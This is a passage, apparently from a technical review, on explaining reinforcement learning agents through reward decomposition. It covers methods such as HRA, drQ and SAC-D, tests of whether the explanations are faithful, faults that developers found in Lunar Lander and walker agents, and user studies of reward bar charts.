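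The researchers first trained an ordinary drQ agent and put it halfway between the two places. It slightly preferred to go right, and the obstacle values were close to zero. The chart couldn't rule out that the robot would take one step right and then turn back toward the obstacle, though a reader might assume it would carry on to the right. When the researchers marked the right-hand place as already visited, without moving the robot, the obstacle penalties became noticeably larger.

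One solution was to split the agent into two levels. The upper level chooses a subgoal from 121 points on a grid. The lower level receives that subgoal as part of its state, moves toward it in steps of 25 centimetres, and learns its component values with drQ. Each explanation shows the usual bars and the current subgoal.

When the subgoal was beyond the obstacle, the robot moved south, and the RDX showed that this avoided a larger obstacle penalty. When the robot did not have to pass the obstacle to reach the subgoal, it moved east because that was better for navigation. The obstacle penalty for moving east was ten times as large in the first case, even though the step led to the same position. This difference would look like an error if the subgoal were not shown, but it makes sense because the robot still had to get past the obstacle in the first case.

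Rietz and colleagues designed the hierarchy by hand and had to write a separate reward for each level. The upper level's reward was a single number in this experiment, so the explanation shows which subgoal the robot is pursuing but not why it chose that one. The lower level's values also cover a shorter stretch ahead, which makes them easier to interpret, but they may leave out an obstacle beyond the current subgoal.

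The values can be inaccurate even when the subgoal is known. A small obstacle bar might mean the robot has learned to keep its distance, or that it hasn't yet learned that obstacles are bad. The researchers found that the obstacle values kept changing drastically long after the robot's success rate had reached almost 100%. A developer who stopped training as soon as the robot performed well could therefore get a very strange explanation. The comparison is also based on only a few example states, and nobody has tested whether subgoals help users.

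### What in the state matters to each component

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* tries to connect each component to the parts of the state that cause it. Saliency maps can do this badly. In the Atari game Gopher, a farmer protects carrots by hitting a gopher and filling its holes. A saliency map for the hole-filling component highlighted the scoreboard, but the change in score is an effect of filling a hole, not a cause.

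The method learns a *mask* for each component, which hides part of the state. Training encourages each mask to keep enough information for its component, hide as much of the rest as possible, and overlap as little as possible with the other masks. The designer also has to identify something irrelevant, such as the scoreboard, so that training can alter it and teach the network to ignore the change.

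The method has two versions. R-Mask learns to split the immediate reward into parts, each predicted from a masked state. In Q-Mask, the designer supplies the reward components, and the agent learns each component's value from the masked state alone. An R-Mask agent, by contrast, computes its Q-values from the full state, so its masks show what predicts the immediate reward, not what determined the decision.

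The researchers measured how often an R-Mask agent would make the same decision from the masked state as from the full one. They also trained a version without the pressure to keep masks small and separate.

| Game and version | Same decision | Share of state kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, R-Mask | 85% | 11% |
| Gopher, without the pressure | 80% | 49% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, R-Mask | 66% | 44% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, without the pressure | 88% | 93% |

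The Gopher result is impressive because the agent usually made the same decision even with most of the screen masked. In Ms. Pac-Man, R-Mask would have changed about a third of the decisions. The alternative would have changed fewer, but only because it hid almost nothing, which makes it useless as an explanation.

Ms. Pac-Man was harder partly because its rewards depend on one another. Pac-Man can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill, and the masks for ghosts and pills often looked alike. The rewards still add up, although the paper describes this dependence as a violation of additivity. They share causes, so the masks cannot separate them cleanly.

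A small grid with one monster and one treasure allowed a stricter test because the correct masks were known. The treasure reward depends on the positions of the agent and the treasure, and the monster penalty on the positions of the agent and the monster. Q-Mask found nearly the right masks, with an average error score of 0.5, where anything below 1 counts as good. R-Mask scored 1.9, and its treasure mask still included the monster's position. R-Mask's reward predictions were still quite accurate. In one state, it predicted a total of 2.0 for stepping onto a treasure worth 2. Accurate reward predictions therefore don't guarantee that a mask identifies the right causes. R-Mask's masks looked better than Q-Mask's on Atari, but the researchers had no correct masks to compare them with there.

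Q-Mask has the same problem as the Pac-Boy learners that received only part of the state. If the agent has to walk around the monster to reach the treasure, a mask that hides the monster makes the estimate of the treasure's value less accurate. This barely affected performance in the small grid, where the average return was 1.97 for Q-Mask and 2 for R-Mask. In Ms. Pac-Man, Q-Mask scored 19.8 and R-Mask 27.9, though the researchers also suspected unstable training there.

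## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the agent

People who call a reward decomposition explanation faithful may be making any of three claims:

1. The bars add up to the number that the agent compares when it chooses an action.
2. The bars match the rewards that the agent's policy goes on to collect.
3. The agent's network computes with the concepts named on the bars. The crash bar, for instance, would depend on something inside the network that keeps track of obstacles.

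An explanation can satisfy the first claim without satisfying the others.

Researchers use similar words for different claims, so a fidelity score means little unless the reader knows what they compared. Lin and colleagues call an explanation *sound* if its weighted differences add up to the gap between the two Q-values, which concerns only the arithmetic. *xSRL* (2024) describes a system that explains an agent's task and risk values, and it measures fidelity by comparing the explanation with the agent's own values. An explanation with a perfect score would therefore reproduce the agent's mistakes. Patel and colleagues call CrystalBox's explanations high-fidelity because its forecasts come close to the rewards that follow. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that criteria can rank the same explanations differently because they differ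 in which comparisons they use, how they score them and how they combine the scores.

| Method | Adds up to the number the agent compares | Matches the rewards its policy collects | Computes with the named concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | Yes | No | Only in the final sum |
| drSARSA | Yes | For the exploring policy | Only in the final sum |
| drQ | Yes | After enough training in a table; a network needs testing | Only in the final sum |
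| Decomposed critic | Adds up to the critic's total, but the actor chooses | For the actor's policy, if the critic is accurate | Only in the critic's final sum |
| Frozen-policy decomposition | Not necessarily | Yes, if it fits well | No, it is a separate model |
| Embedded self-prediction | Yes, after weighting | If the predictions are accurate | Only from the predicted features to the Q-value |

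### Checking sums and signs

The simplest test is to add up the component values for every action in a few thousand recorded states and compare the sums with the totals the agent uses. For HRA, drSARSA and drQ, a gap larger than rounding error means a programming mistake, such as a chart that omits a component or uses values from an old copy of the network. For a frozen policy, the gap measures how far the new values are from the agent's own. HRA passes this test perfectly, so passing is not evidence that the component values predict future rewards correctly.

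The next test uses what the designer knows about each component. One that only ever gives penalties can't have a positive value, and a bonus of 100 points that the agent can earn once can't be worth more than 100. MacGlashan and colleagues found that their Lunar Lander agent's crash values drifted back and forth across zero after it had learned to land. They corrected this by capping the training target at zero,

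$$y_{\text{crash}} = \min\big(0,\; r_{\text{crash}} + \gamma\, Q_{\text{crash}}(s',a')\big)$$

and by adding a training penalty for positive predictions. The agent landed no better than before, but its crash values were easier to interpret. The problem was worst when the researchers shrank the agent's memory of past experience to 20,000 steps. A cap like this can also hide a symptom, because a value with the right sign may still be the wrong size.

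A sign check depends on knowing exactly what rewards the component gives. Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed huge positive values in HRA for components they described as giving only negative rewards, such as the velocity penalty. But in the standard Lunar Lander code, this component gives the change in the agent's speed score, so its reward is positive whenever the lander slows down. A positive velocity value therefore isn't an error in itself. Its size is a better test, since without discounting the component's total future reward can be at most 100 times the lander's current speed.

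### Comparing the bars with actual rewards

In a small environment with known probabilities, a program can calculate the correct component values. It keeps the agent's policy $\pi$ fixed, starts every value at zero and repeats the update

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow R_c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, Q_c(s',\pi(s'))$$

until the numbers stop changing. The Cliffworld experiment used exact values of this kind to show that HRA's bars didn't describe its own policy.

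Larger environments need *rollouts*, which are simulated runs from a chosen state:

1. Put the simulator in the state and take one of the two actions in the explanation.
2. Follow the agent's policy to the end of the episode, with exploration off if people will use the agent that way.
3. Add up the discounted rewards of each component separately.
4. Repeat many times and average each component's return.
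5. Do the same for the other action, then compare both averages and their difference with the bars.

The average of $n$ rollouts has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the returns. If a component's return has a standard deviation of 4 points, reducing the standard error to 0.2 takes $(4/0.2)^2 = 400$ rollouts, and halving it again takes four times as many. The same rollouts measure every component, so a chart with ten bars needs no more rollouts than a chart with two, unless some components are noisier.

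An RDX needs more rollouts because it compares two actions. With 400 rollouts for each action, the standard error of the difference is about 0.28. Reducing it to 0.2 takes 800 rollouts for each action, or 1,600 in total. A developer can use far fewer by exposing both actions to the same random events, such as the same gusts of wind. If this gives the two returns a correlation of 0.8, 160 pairs of rollouts are enough to reach a standard error of 0.2.

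Rare penalties take the most rollouts to check. Suppose a crash subtracts 100 points and happens in 1% of runs. The correct value is −1 (ignoring discounting), but the returns have a standard deviation of about 10, so reaching a standard error of 0.2 takes about 2,500 rollouts. With only 100 rollouts, there is a 37% chance of seeing no crashes. The average and spread would then both be zero, and the developer might conclude that the agent's accurate crash bar was wrong.

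Long episodes add to the computation required. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* bounds the error from stopping a forecast early. If a reward component is between -1 and 1 at each step, stopping after $H$ steps changes its forecast by at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rollout has to run for 619 steps before this bound falls below 0.2.

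A network can fit its training targets well and still be wrong about the policy's average return, so a low training error is not enough, even though it takes less computation to check. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) measures the two kinds of error separately by running many continuations from the same state. It finds that PPO critics tend to give similar values to different states within a single language model response, and that the same flattening occurs in a small test environment and grows with the number of states. Those critics predict a single reward and don't compare actions, but similar flattening in a decomposed critic could shrink the differences that an explanation is supposed to show.

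Rollouts also require a simulator that can return to a chosen state. On a physical robot, a developer can instead compare the forecasts with the rewards in recorded episodes. MacGlashan and colleagues did this in Lunar Lander, where the forecast for the landing bonus went flat after touchdown although the true discounted return kept rising. Many steps pass before the simulator gives the bonus, and the agent's observations don't change in the meantime. The researchers fitted one model of the landing return with the original observations and another that also received the time since the lander stopped moving. On 200 new landings, the extra observation reduced the typical error over the last 25 steps from 5.61 points to 1.05. However, recorded episodes can only test forecasts for actions the agent took.

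### Errors gather where explanations look

The agent has much less experience of the rejected action than of the chosen one. With four actions and 10% exploration, 1,000 visits to a state include about 925 tries of the preferred action and 25 of each alternative. If the agent estimated each action's value by averaging returns with a standard deviation of 4, the standard error would be 0.13 for the preferred action and 0.8 for an alternative. The difference between the two estimates would have a standard error of 0.81, almost all of it from the rejected action. Real agents don't learn by simple averaging, but they also have less data on the actions they reject.

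Errors that the two actions don't share can also add up. If a component is 0.5 too high for one action and 0.5 too low for the other, that component's bar in the RDX is off by 1.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* measured errors for chosen and rejected actions separately. The researchers trained a simulated taxi to pick up a passenger and drop them off without running out of fuel, while random traffic sometimes held it in place. They then froze the policy and learned to forecast the probability of six events at each future step. To test the forecasts, they calculated exact probabilities for the states that the taxi visited in 10,000 episodes. These are the largest errors, averaged over ten repetitions:

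| Event | Chosen actions | Rejected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Move | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Traffic | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Drop-off | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Out of fuel | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Pick-up | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuel | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The average errors were tiny and roughly similar for both groups, and for drop-offs they were smaller for rejected actions. This is good evidence that a frozen policy's forecasts can be accurate overall. But a developer looks at one comparison at a time, often because something odd happened, and could easily encounter one of the large errors. The taxi loses 100 points if it runs out of fuel, so an error of 0.34 in the probability of running out at one step amounts to 34 points before discounting.

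The table probably exaggerates the contrast because each state has one chosen action and several rejected ones, and the largest of many errors tends to exceed the largest of a few. On the other hand, the taxi's world is small enough to explore thoroughly, unlike most environments.

Lin and colleagues ran rollouts for every action, including those the agent would reject, which is the right way to test an explanation that compares actions. However, they took their test states from the agent's own runs, so the test did not cover unusual situations.

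### The right choice for the wrong reasons

Component errors that cancel in the total can reverse the apparent reasons for a choice. In this made-up example, a racing agent prefers swerving to holding the line:

| Swerve minus hold the line | Progress | Crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct difference | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| Error | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| Agent's difference | +3 | 0 | +3 |

The agent correctly swerves, and its preference for swerving is exactly as strong as it should be. But its chart attributes that preference to faster progress, with no contribution from avoiding a crash. Swerving actually slows progress and is worthwhile only because it avoids a crash.

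A high score on the track would not reveal this, and neither would the sum check. The signs may also look correct, since all the crash values can be negative. Rollouts would show it immediately if the developer compared each component and not just the total.

The chart accurately records the agent's decision, because the agent did add up these numbers and the total was higher for swerving. But the numbers are inaccurate forecasts, so the chart is more reliable for some uses than others. It has shown a developer looking for faults in the agent two of them, but a developer who concludes from it that the car would keep going straight if swerving were slower could be badly mistaken about how the car will behave after more training, when the forecasts improve.

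### Two ways to remove a component

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual fidelity test in this field, which removes whatever an explanation marks as critical and measures how much worse the agent performs. With reward components, a developer can either leave a component out of the sum when the agent chooses an action or retrain the agent without that reward, and the two methods can give opposite results.

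Suppose a car can take a mountain road or a valley road, and rewards are not discounted. The valley road is worth 7 for progress and −2 for crashes. The mountain road later splits into a fast descent, worth 10 for progress and −8 for crashes, and a slow descent, worth 6 and 0. The current agent would take the slow descent.

| | Mountain road | Valley road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 6 + 0 = 6 | 7 − 2 = 5 | Mountain |
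| Crash values left out of the sum | 6 | 7 | Valley |
| Retrained without the crash penalty | 10 | 7 | Mountain |

Leaving out the crash values tests whether this choice depends on the agent's crash forecasts. It does, because without them the car would take the valley road. Retraining shows what an agent would do if it had never received the crash penalty. It would still take the mountain road, but it would descend recklessly. The second row can't show this because the 6 points for the mountain road are based on a slow descent, which only makes sense for an agent that avoids crashes.

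Leaving out a component requires no training and suits questions about one decision. Retraining without it is the right test for a designer considering a change to the reward, but it requires a full training run, and usually several, because two agents trained on identical rewards can differ by chance. A single retrained agent isn't enough to show that the missing reward caused the difference.

In *Strategy Masking*, Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) trained an agent to play Coup, a card game in which players can claim to hold cards they don't have. The agent learned separate values for winning, lying and two other behaviours, but only winning counted toward its choices in training. After training, the researchers varied the weight on the lying component from −5 to 5 and had the agent play 5,000 games at each setting. With a weight of 1, up to 70% of its actions were lies and it won less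 often. With negative weights, it almost stopped lying and its win rate hardly changed.

This is strong evidence that the lying values affected the agent's choices once they had a weight. But Keane and colleagues point out that the agent can't adjust its policy to a weight that changes after training. Its bars still predict the rewards of an agent that plays only to win, so they stop matching future rewards once the new weight changes its behaviour.

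The Coup result also shows why a drop in performance is a poor measure of fidelity for reward components. Punishing lies changed many decisions but led to few additional losses, so the lying component would have seemed unimportant if judged by wins alone. Counting how many decisions change is a more direct test.

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark in which a language model would use an explanation method to diagnose and repair a faulty agent. The method's score would depend on the rewards that the agents earn. This would measure whether explanations are useful, which is arguably what developers care about most. It wouldn't show whether each bar was accurate, since a partly wrong chart might still point to the right fault. The paper has no results yet.

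### What being built into the agent guarantees

Supporters of reward decomposition can argue that its explanations are faithful because the decomposition is part of the agent. A drQ agent must add up its component values to choose an action, whereas a saliency map or a simulation comes from a separate procedure that may have little to do with the decision. Lin and colleagues make this argument for embedded self-prediction, objecting that explanations based on simulating the policy aren't tied to the calculation behind the agent's preference.

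The argument is correct about the arithmetic of agents that choose actions by value, but it doesn't extend to actor-critic agents or to values learned for a frozen policy. Even where the argument holds, the forecasts can be inaccurate, as HRA demonstrates.

A reward decomposition explanation doesn't show how the network produces each component value. If a racing agent's crash value at a certain bend is −5, the network may have detected the barrier there, or it may only have learned that cars tend to crash at that bend. The explanation looks the same in both cases. If someone removed the barrier, the crash value would rise toward zero in the first case and stay at −5 in the second. Trying such changes is a good practical test because it needs no access to the network's internals, but it wouldn't show which calculation inside the network responded to the barrier.

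Researchers have begun to look for such calculations in other reinforcement learning agents. A common tool is a *linear probe*, a simple model that predicts a concept from a network's internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes on an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban to predict, for each square of the board, concepts that depend on how the agent behaves. The researchers trained the probes on about 107,000 steps of play and tested them on another 26,000.

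*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a different tool, a sparse autoencoder, to study an agent that selects shapes and buckets. A sparse autoencoder converts a network's activity into a list of features, few of which are active at once. The researchers trained theirs to preserve the information needed to predict the agent's action preferences, then compared the features with concepts such as the selected shape.

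A probe can succeed even if the agent doesn't use the concept it detects. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a powerful probe may learn the task by itself instead of revealing something already in the network. To test the crash bar convincingly, a researcher would first find network activity that tracks the distance to the nearest obstacle, then alter that activity and check that the crash value moves as it should while unrelated values don't change.

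Nobody seems to have published such a test on the component values of a reward-decomposed agent. The Sokoban and shape-sorting studies examine agents' policies, and the recent measurements of fidelity, such as the taxi experiment, compare forecasts with outcomes. The claim that these networks compute with the concepts named in their labels is therefore untested, except for the final step, which combines the components.

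### Does splitting the reward change the agent?

A company might train a decomposed agent to explain an ordinary one it already uses. This works only if the two agents make the same decisions, as they do with tabular drQ.

Neural networks can behave differently. Let $e_c$ be the error in component $c$. Ordinary training reduces the squared error of the total, and decomposed training reduces the sum of the squared component errors:

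$$\Big(\sum_c e_c\Big)^2 \quad \text{compared with} \quad \sum_c e_c^2$$

If two components have errors of +5 and −5, the ordinary loss is zero, but the decomposed loss is 50, so training continues to change the network, including any layers the components share. With hidden layers, these changes generally affect the total as well, though they would cancel in a linear network with the same inputs for every component and plain gradient descent. The decomposed loss therefore pushes the component values toward the truth, but it can also lead to a different policy than the ordinary loss would.

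The experiments confirm that splitting can affect training. For example, SAC-D failed on the Ant robot without CAGrad. Li and colleagues split a robot's critic to change how it learned, because real camera images had produced much larger training gradients than simulation. They found that the split helped most where estimating values was the main difficulty. Keane and colleagues report that a finer split of the reward required a larger network, so the explained agent can also differ from the original in size.

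An agent trained on decomposed rewards can match an ordinary agent's average score while choosing different actions. A better test than comparing scores is to show both agents the same recorded states and count how often they choose the same action. The baseline is how often two ordinary agents trained from different random seeds agree. If they agree in 85% of states and the decomposed agent agrees with each of them in 84%, splitting the reward has probably changed the agent's choices little more than a new seed would. The comparisons of SAC-D with SAC and of embedded self-prediction with DQN report scores but not agreement, so they don't show how often the decomposed agent would have chosen differently. If a company needs to explain the agent it already uses, it is safer to freeze that agent's policy and learn the component values afterwards.

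## What the explanations have revealed to developers and lay users

Researchers have used component values to find faults in their own agents and were able to repair some of those faults. Reward bars usually helped people with no training in AI describe which rewards an agent was pursuing, but there is much less evidence that the bars helped anyone predict what the agent would do next.

### Faults that developers found

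Juozapaitis and colleagues studied drDQN and HRA agents in Lunar Lander. MacGlashan and colleagues studied SAC-D agents in Lunar Lander and in Bipedal Walker Hardcore, where a simulated two-legged robot has to get past obstacles. The last column shows whether the researchers tested each diagnosis by changing something or only inferred it from the component values.

| Agent | Visible symptom | Component evidence | Diagnosis | Test |
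|---|---|---|---|---|
| drDQN lander | None, it lands safely | Velocity and distance terms decide most choices | Shaping outweighs the real objectives | None |
| HRA lander | Crashes or flies off the screen | Fuel, velocity and tilt favour leaving the engines off | Each head plans only for itself | Partial: agents with other update rules learned to land |
| HRA lander | The same crashes | Huge positive values for penalties | The optimiser causes small errors, which then grow | None reported |
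| SAC-D lander | None, it lands safely | The landing forecast goes flat after touchdown | An input is missing | Adding the input corrected the forecast |
| SAC-D lander | None, it lands safely | Crash values rise above zero | Training allows impossible values | A cap kept the values negative |
| SAC-D walker | Stands still early in training | The fall penalty has the most influence | The penalty discourages exploration | Lowering its weight at first led to more progress |

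In half of these cases the lander was landing safely, so nobody watching it would have suspected a fault.

### Shaping rewards that decide the landing

In one state, the drDQN lander is close to the pad and fires its main engine instead of doing nothing. Juozapaitis and colleagues thought that avoiding a crash should be the main reason for this choice. But the shaping terms for velocity and distance to the pad dominated the MSX, and the real objectives had little influence. The researchers saw the same pattern at most other decisions, and in the drDSARSA agent too.

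MacGlashan and colleagues found something similar with a different algorithm and measure. They calculated each reward component's influence, meaning how strongly it affects the agent's action, and averaged it over ten training runs. The crash penalty was more influential early in training than later. The shaping terms for position, tilt and velocity stayed highly influential throughout, which the researchers took as a possible sign that the agent relied on them too much.

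So the pattern is probably real, and it fits the large share of points that come from shaping in the standard code. It is less clear whether the pattern is a fault. The crash penalty can be important to the agent even when the crash bar is short. Component values in drDQN assume greedy play from the next step on, and a lander that skips one burn can usually fire its engine a moment later. If it has a 1% chance of crashing after either action, both crash values are about −1 and the difference is zero, even if the agent learned to brake because of the penalty.

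Neither team reports retraining a lander with weaker shaping rewards. A developer could do this and count the safe landings, but would have to keep the distance term, since no other reward favours landing on the pad.

### An agent that crashes

The HRA lander got worse as training went on. It either rose until it left the screen or toppled over and fell. Shortly before one crash, it did nothing instead of firing its main engine, and the RDX showed that doing nothing had advantages on fuel, velocity and stability. Juozapaitis and colleagues concluded that the agent was ending its episodes quickly to avoid further penalties, and they attributed this to HRA optimising each component separately.

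The drDQN and drDSARSA agents, which differ from HRA only in the next action that their training targets assume, learned to land consistently. This is good evidence that the separate heads caused the failure, but weaker evidence that the agent was trying to end the episode. Once the fuel head has converged, its values assume that the engines will stay off from the next step on, so crashing early wouldn't save any fuel. Doing nothing saves only the 0.3-point penalty for one burn. The crash head's values assume that every later action will go toward preventing a crash, so they barely fall if the agent waits a step. An agent that adds up these values could keep postponing the burn until it was too late, much as the agent with two goals stays where it is forever. The bars are consistent with either explanation, and the researchers didn't run an experiment to distinguish them.

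The HRA agent also had huge positive values for components that the researchers describe as pure penalties. The researchers traced these values to Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the size of each change to a network's weights. Early in training, Adam left some of the values slightly above zero. The agent then used these values in its training targets, and the error grew.

HRA is especially vulnerable to overestimation because each head's training target uses that head's own highest estimate. If four actions all have a true fuel value of zero and the head estimates them at −0.2, −0.1, 0 and 0.3, the target uses 0.3. The Adam optimiser may plausibly contribute, but the paper doesn't compare it with another optimiser. The researchers' example, the velocity term, is also doubtful because velocity isn't a pure penalty. A positive value for fuel, which is only a penalty, would be a clear error.

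### Repairs that worked

MacGlashan and colleagues tested more of their diagnoses. To correct the flat landing forecast, they added an input equal to the number of steps since every velocity fell below 0.001, divided by 40. This reduced the error and raised the correlation between the forecast and the actual return over the last 25 steps from 0.521 to 0.996.

The result confirms that leaving out the input made the forecast worse. It doesn't show that the agent would fly better with the input, because the researchers fitted both forecasts to flights by the same policy, which they had trained without it.

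Capping the crash values prevents the symptom but doesn't identify its cause. Applying the same cap to the HRA agent's fuel values would have been an easy way to test whether positive errors in those values contributed to the crashes.

The walking robot is the best example of a diagnosis that improved behaviour. A robot that moves at random falls over far more often than it walks, so it learns about falling first. Early in training, the fall penalty influenced the agent's actions most, and for many episodes the robot did not move and predicted almost no forward progress. As the agent improved, forward progress came to influence its actions more than the fall penalty did.

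The researchers suspected that the penalty was stopping the robot from trying to walk, so they multiplied it by a weight that rose gradually from 0.01 to 1, which restored the original reward by the end. This is simple with a decomposed critic because the weight applies only when the agent adds up its component values. The critic can keep predicting the same components as the weight changes, while an ordinary critic would have to relearn its total each time.

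Over ten training runs, agents with the changing weight made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 updates than agents with a constant weight. This supports the diagnosis, although SAC-D eventually learned to walk well without the changing weight.

Anyone who repeats the experiment should plot the schedule first. The paper describes a weight that comes close to 1 after a million updates, but its formula is

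$$w(t) = \tanh\big(0.0004\,(t-100)\big)$$

for $t \geq 100$. This passes 0.96 after only about 5,100 updates. For the first 100 updates, the printed rule gives a weight of about 0.000004 instead of 0.01.

Another finding about the walker rests only on reading the influence values. In one run, progress had more influence than falling except when the robot was about to fall into a pit and, later, when it could no longer move forward and stood still. The fall penalty remained dominant after the robot got stuck. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the agent stands still to avoid falling when it is stuck, and that more exploration might help if the obstacle is passable.

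These developers all studied agents they had built, on familiar tasks with public reward code. They also chose which cases to publish, so the cases can't show how often a chart leads a developer to the wrong diagnosis.

### A dashboard for software engineers

*A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) describes XRL-DINE, a dashboard for debugging software that adapts itself while running, such as a web application. The dashboard combines reward bars with other aids, including a warning when the agent seems uncertain about what to do. The 2023 version of the study involved 54 software engineers. In the 2024 version, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024) gave the dashboard to some of 73 engineers and compared their answers to questions about an agent's decisions with those of a control group. Because the dashboard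 has several parts, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward bars.

To make small differences visible, one of the dashboard's charts subtracts the value of each component's worst action from that component's value for every action. This changes every action's total by the same amount, so the actions stay in the same order, but it can make a component look decisive when it isn't. Suppose a car's crash values are −0.5 for swerving, −0.5 for braking and −8 for accelerating. The adjusted values are 7.5, 7.5 and 0. The chart now shows a long crash bar for swerving, although swerving is no better than braking at avoiding crashes.

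### Reward bars for 124 students

Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Most were familiar with strategy games. They watched an agent control a tank that was surrounded by four objects and had to attack one of them each turn. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends were damaged. It learned values for six reward types, which covered damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

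The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. Everyone predicted the agent's choice in the same 14 decisions, each time before seeing what it did and why. A correct prediction therefore depended on what people had learned from earlier explanations.

At the end, the participants described how the agent worked. The researchers scored each description, awarding up to 25% for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, it maximises its score, it attacks enemies instead of friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. They added a little for further insights and deducted a little for mistakes.

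| Comparison of description scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Everyone who saw bars with everyone who didn't | .0123 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps with everyone who didn't | .0858 |
| People who saw both with people who saw neither | .005 |

The published statistics imply that people who saw both explanations scored roughly 23 percentage points higher than people who saw only the game. Neither explanation by itself produced a significant gain over the game alone, and seeing the bars accounted for only about 5% of the variation in scores across all 124 people.

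Some of the gain may also have come from the instructions, which introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. This strongly hints that the agent maximises its score, one of the four ideas the researchers were marking. Of the 46 people who gave that idea, 36 had seen the bars.

### The paranoid tank

The bars also showed that the agent often predicted large penalties for hurting friends even when it attacked an enemy, a flaw the researchers call paranoia.

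Anderson and colleagues attribute this to drSARSA, whose values include the random moves that the agent makes only in training. For example, suppose two of the four objects on every map are friendly, and the agent loses 100 points for attacking one. With 10% exploration, the agent has a 5% chance of attacking a friend by accident at each decision, an expected loss of 5 points. Over the next three decisions, with the study's discount factor of 0.9, the expected loss totals about 12 points. This loss appears in the bar for every action, including attacks on enemies.

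Only eight of the around 60 participants who saw the reward bars described the paranoia, but no one without the bars did. This suggests that the bars can help some people notice a flaw that is very hard to see from behaviour alone.

The flaw may have affected the agent's choices as well as its charts. If every extra turn seems to risk hurting friends, an early death looks better than it should. The highest-scoring participant gave this as the reason the agent attacked the largest and healthiest enemy base, the one that would damage the agent most.

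drSARSA is a convincing explanation because the algorithm is known to produce such values, but the researchers don't report retraining the agent with drQ to see whether the paranoia disappeared. Some of the expected penalty could also be real. One participant pointed out that the agent might land on a map with four friendly forts, where even a greedy agent would have to attack one.

### Predicting the agent's next move

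The explanations did not consistently help people predict what the agent would do, and nobody's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. At four decisions, at least 75% of the people who saw only the game were right, so they hardly needed an explanation. At three others, people who saw only the game did best, and people who also had both bars and maps did worst. Some of those with both tried to take everything into account, while those with only the game could use a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy".

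The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At every decision, having both added more time than the bars alone and the maps alone added in total.

The bars helped most with enemy tanks. The agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy, which surprised people who thought it should protect its friends. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, reports that the two groups with bars did best at all three decisions that involved a tank. The agent probably behaved this way because none of the six reward types covers damage to an enemy tank, which people could have learned from the chart's labels alone.

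At another decision, everyone who saw bars without saliency maps was wrong. The agent's own health seems to have mattered there, and the bars don't show which inputs affect a value. Even the group that saw both explanations did no better than guessing.

### Bars with summaries of behaviour

Saulières lists six works that combine reward decomposition with another kind of explanation. One reason to combine them is that a bar chart covers a single decision, so somebody has to choose which decision to show. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) uses HIGHLIGHTS for this, a program that picks scenes where the agent's choice of action makes a large difference to its predicted reward.

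One study tested four conditions, in which people saw either important or randomly chosen scenes from the agent's play, as either short videos or still images with reward bars. Excluding careless answers left 127 participants for a motorway driving simulation and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. For each agent, participants compared pairs of reward components and said which one the agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent between them.

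Reward-decomposition bars improved participants' answers in both games, even though the participants who saw them did not see video. Every condition with bars outperformed every condition without them, with p-values between .014 and .018 in the driving simulation and below .001 in Ms. Pac-Man. Choosing important scenes helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only when there were no bars.

The authors also looked at two hard comparisons, where an agent's preferences were close. These are the shares of correct answers:

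| What people saw | Driving: speed over lane changes | Ms. Pac-Man: blue ghosts over pellets |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenes, video | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Important scenes, video | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Random scenes, bars | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Important scenes, bars | 0.55 | 0.31 |

Septon and colleagues see these cases as a sign that combining the two methods can help. The evidence is weak because the confidence intervals for the two conditions with bars overlap in both columns. With three possible answers, guessing would give a score of about 0.33, and no group scored higher than that on the Ms. Pac-Man question.

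### What the use of HRA means for these results

Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, updating each head separately. They write that the component values reflect the agent's true decision-making policy. This is correct in that the agent chooses actions by adding up these values, but the values don't predict the rewards its policy will collect.

The participants could still answer correctly, because the question was about priorities. Suppose a car earns 8 points for each step in the right-hand lane and 3 for each lane change, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its best policy is to stay in the right-hand lane, which is worth 80 discounted points. A drQ chart would show 80 for the lane and 0 for lane changes. HRA's chart would show 80 and 30, because its lane-change value is calculated as if the car changed lanes at every step. Both charts correctly rank the right-hand lane first,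 but someone who read the HRA chart as a forecast would wrongly expect the car to change lanes.

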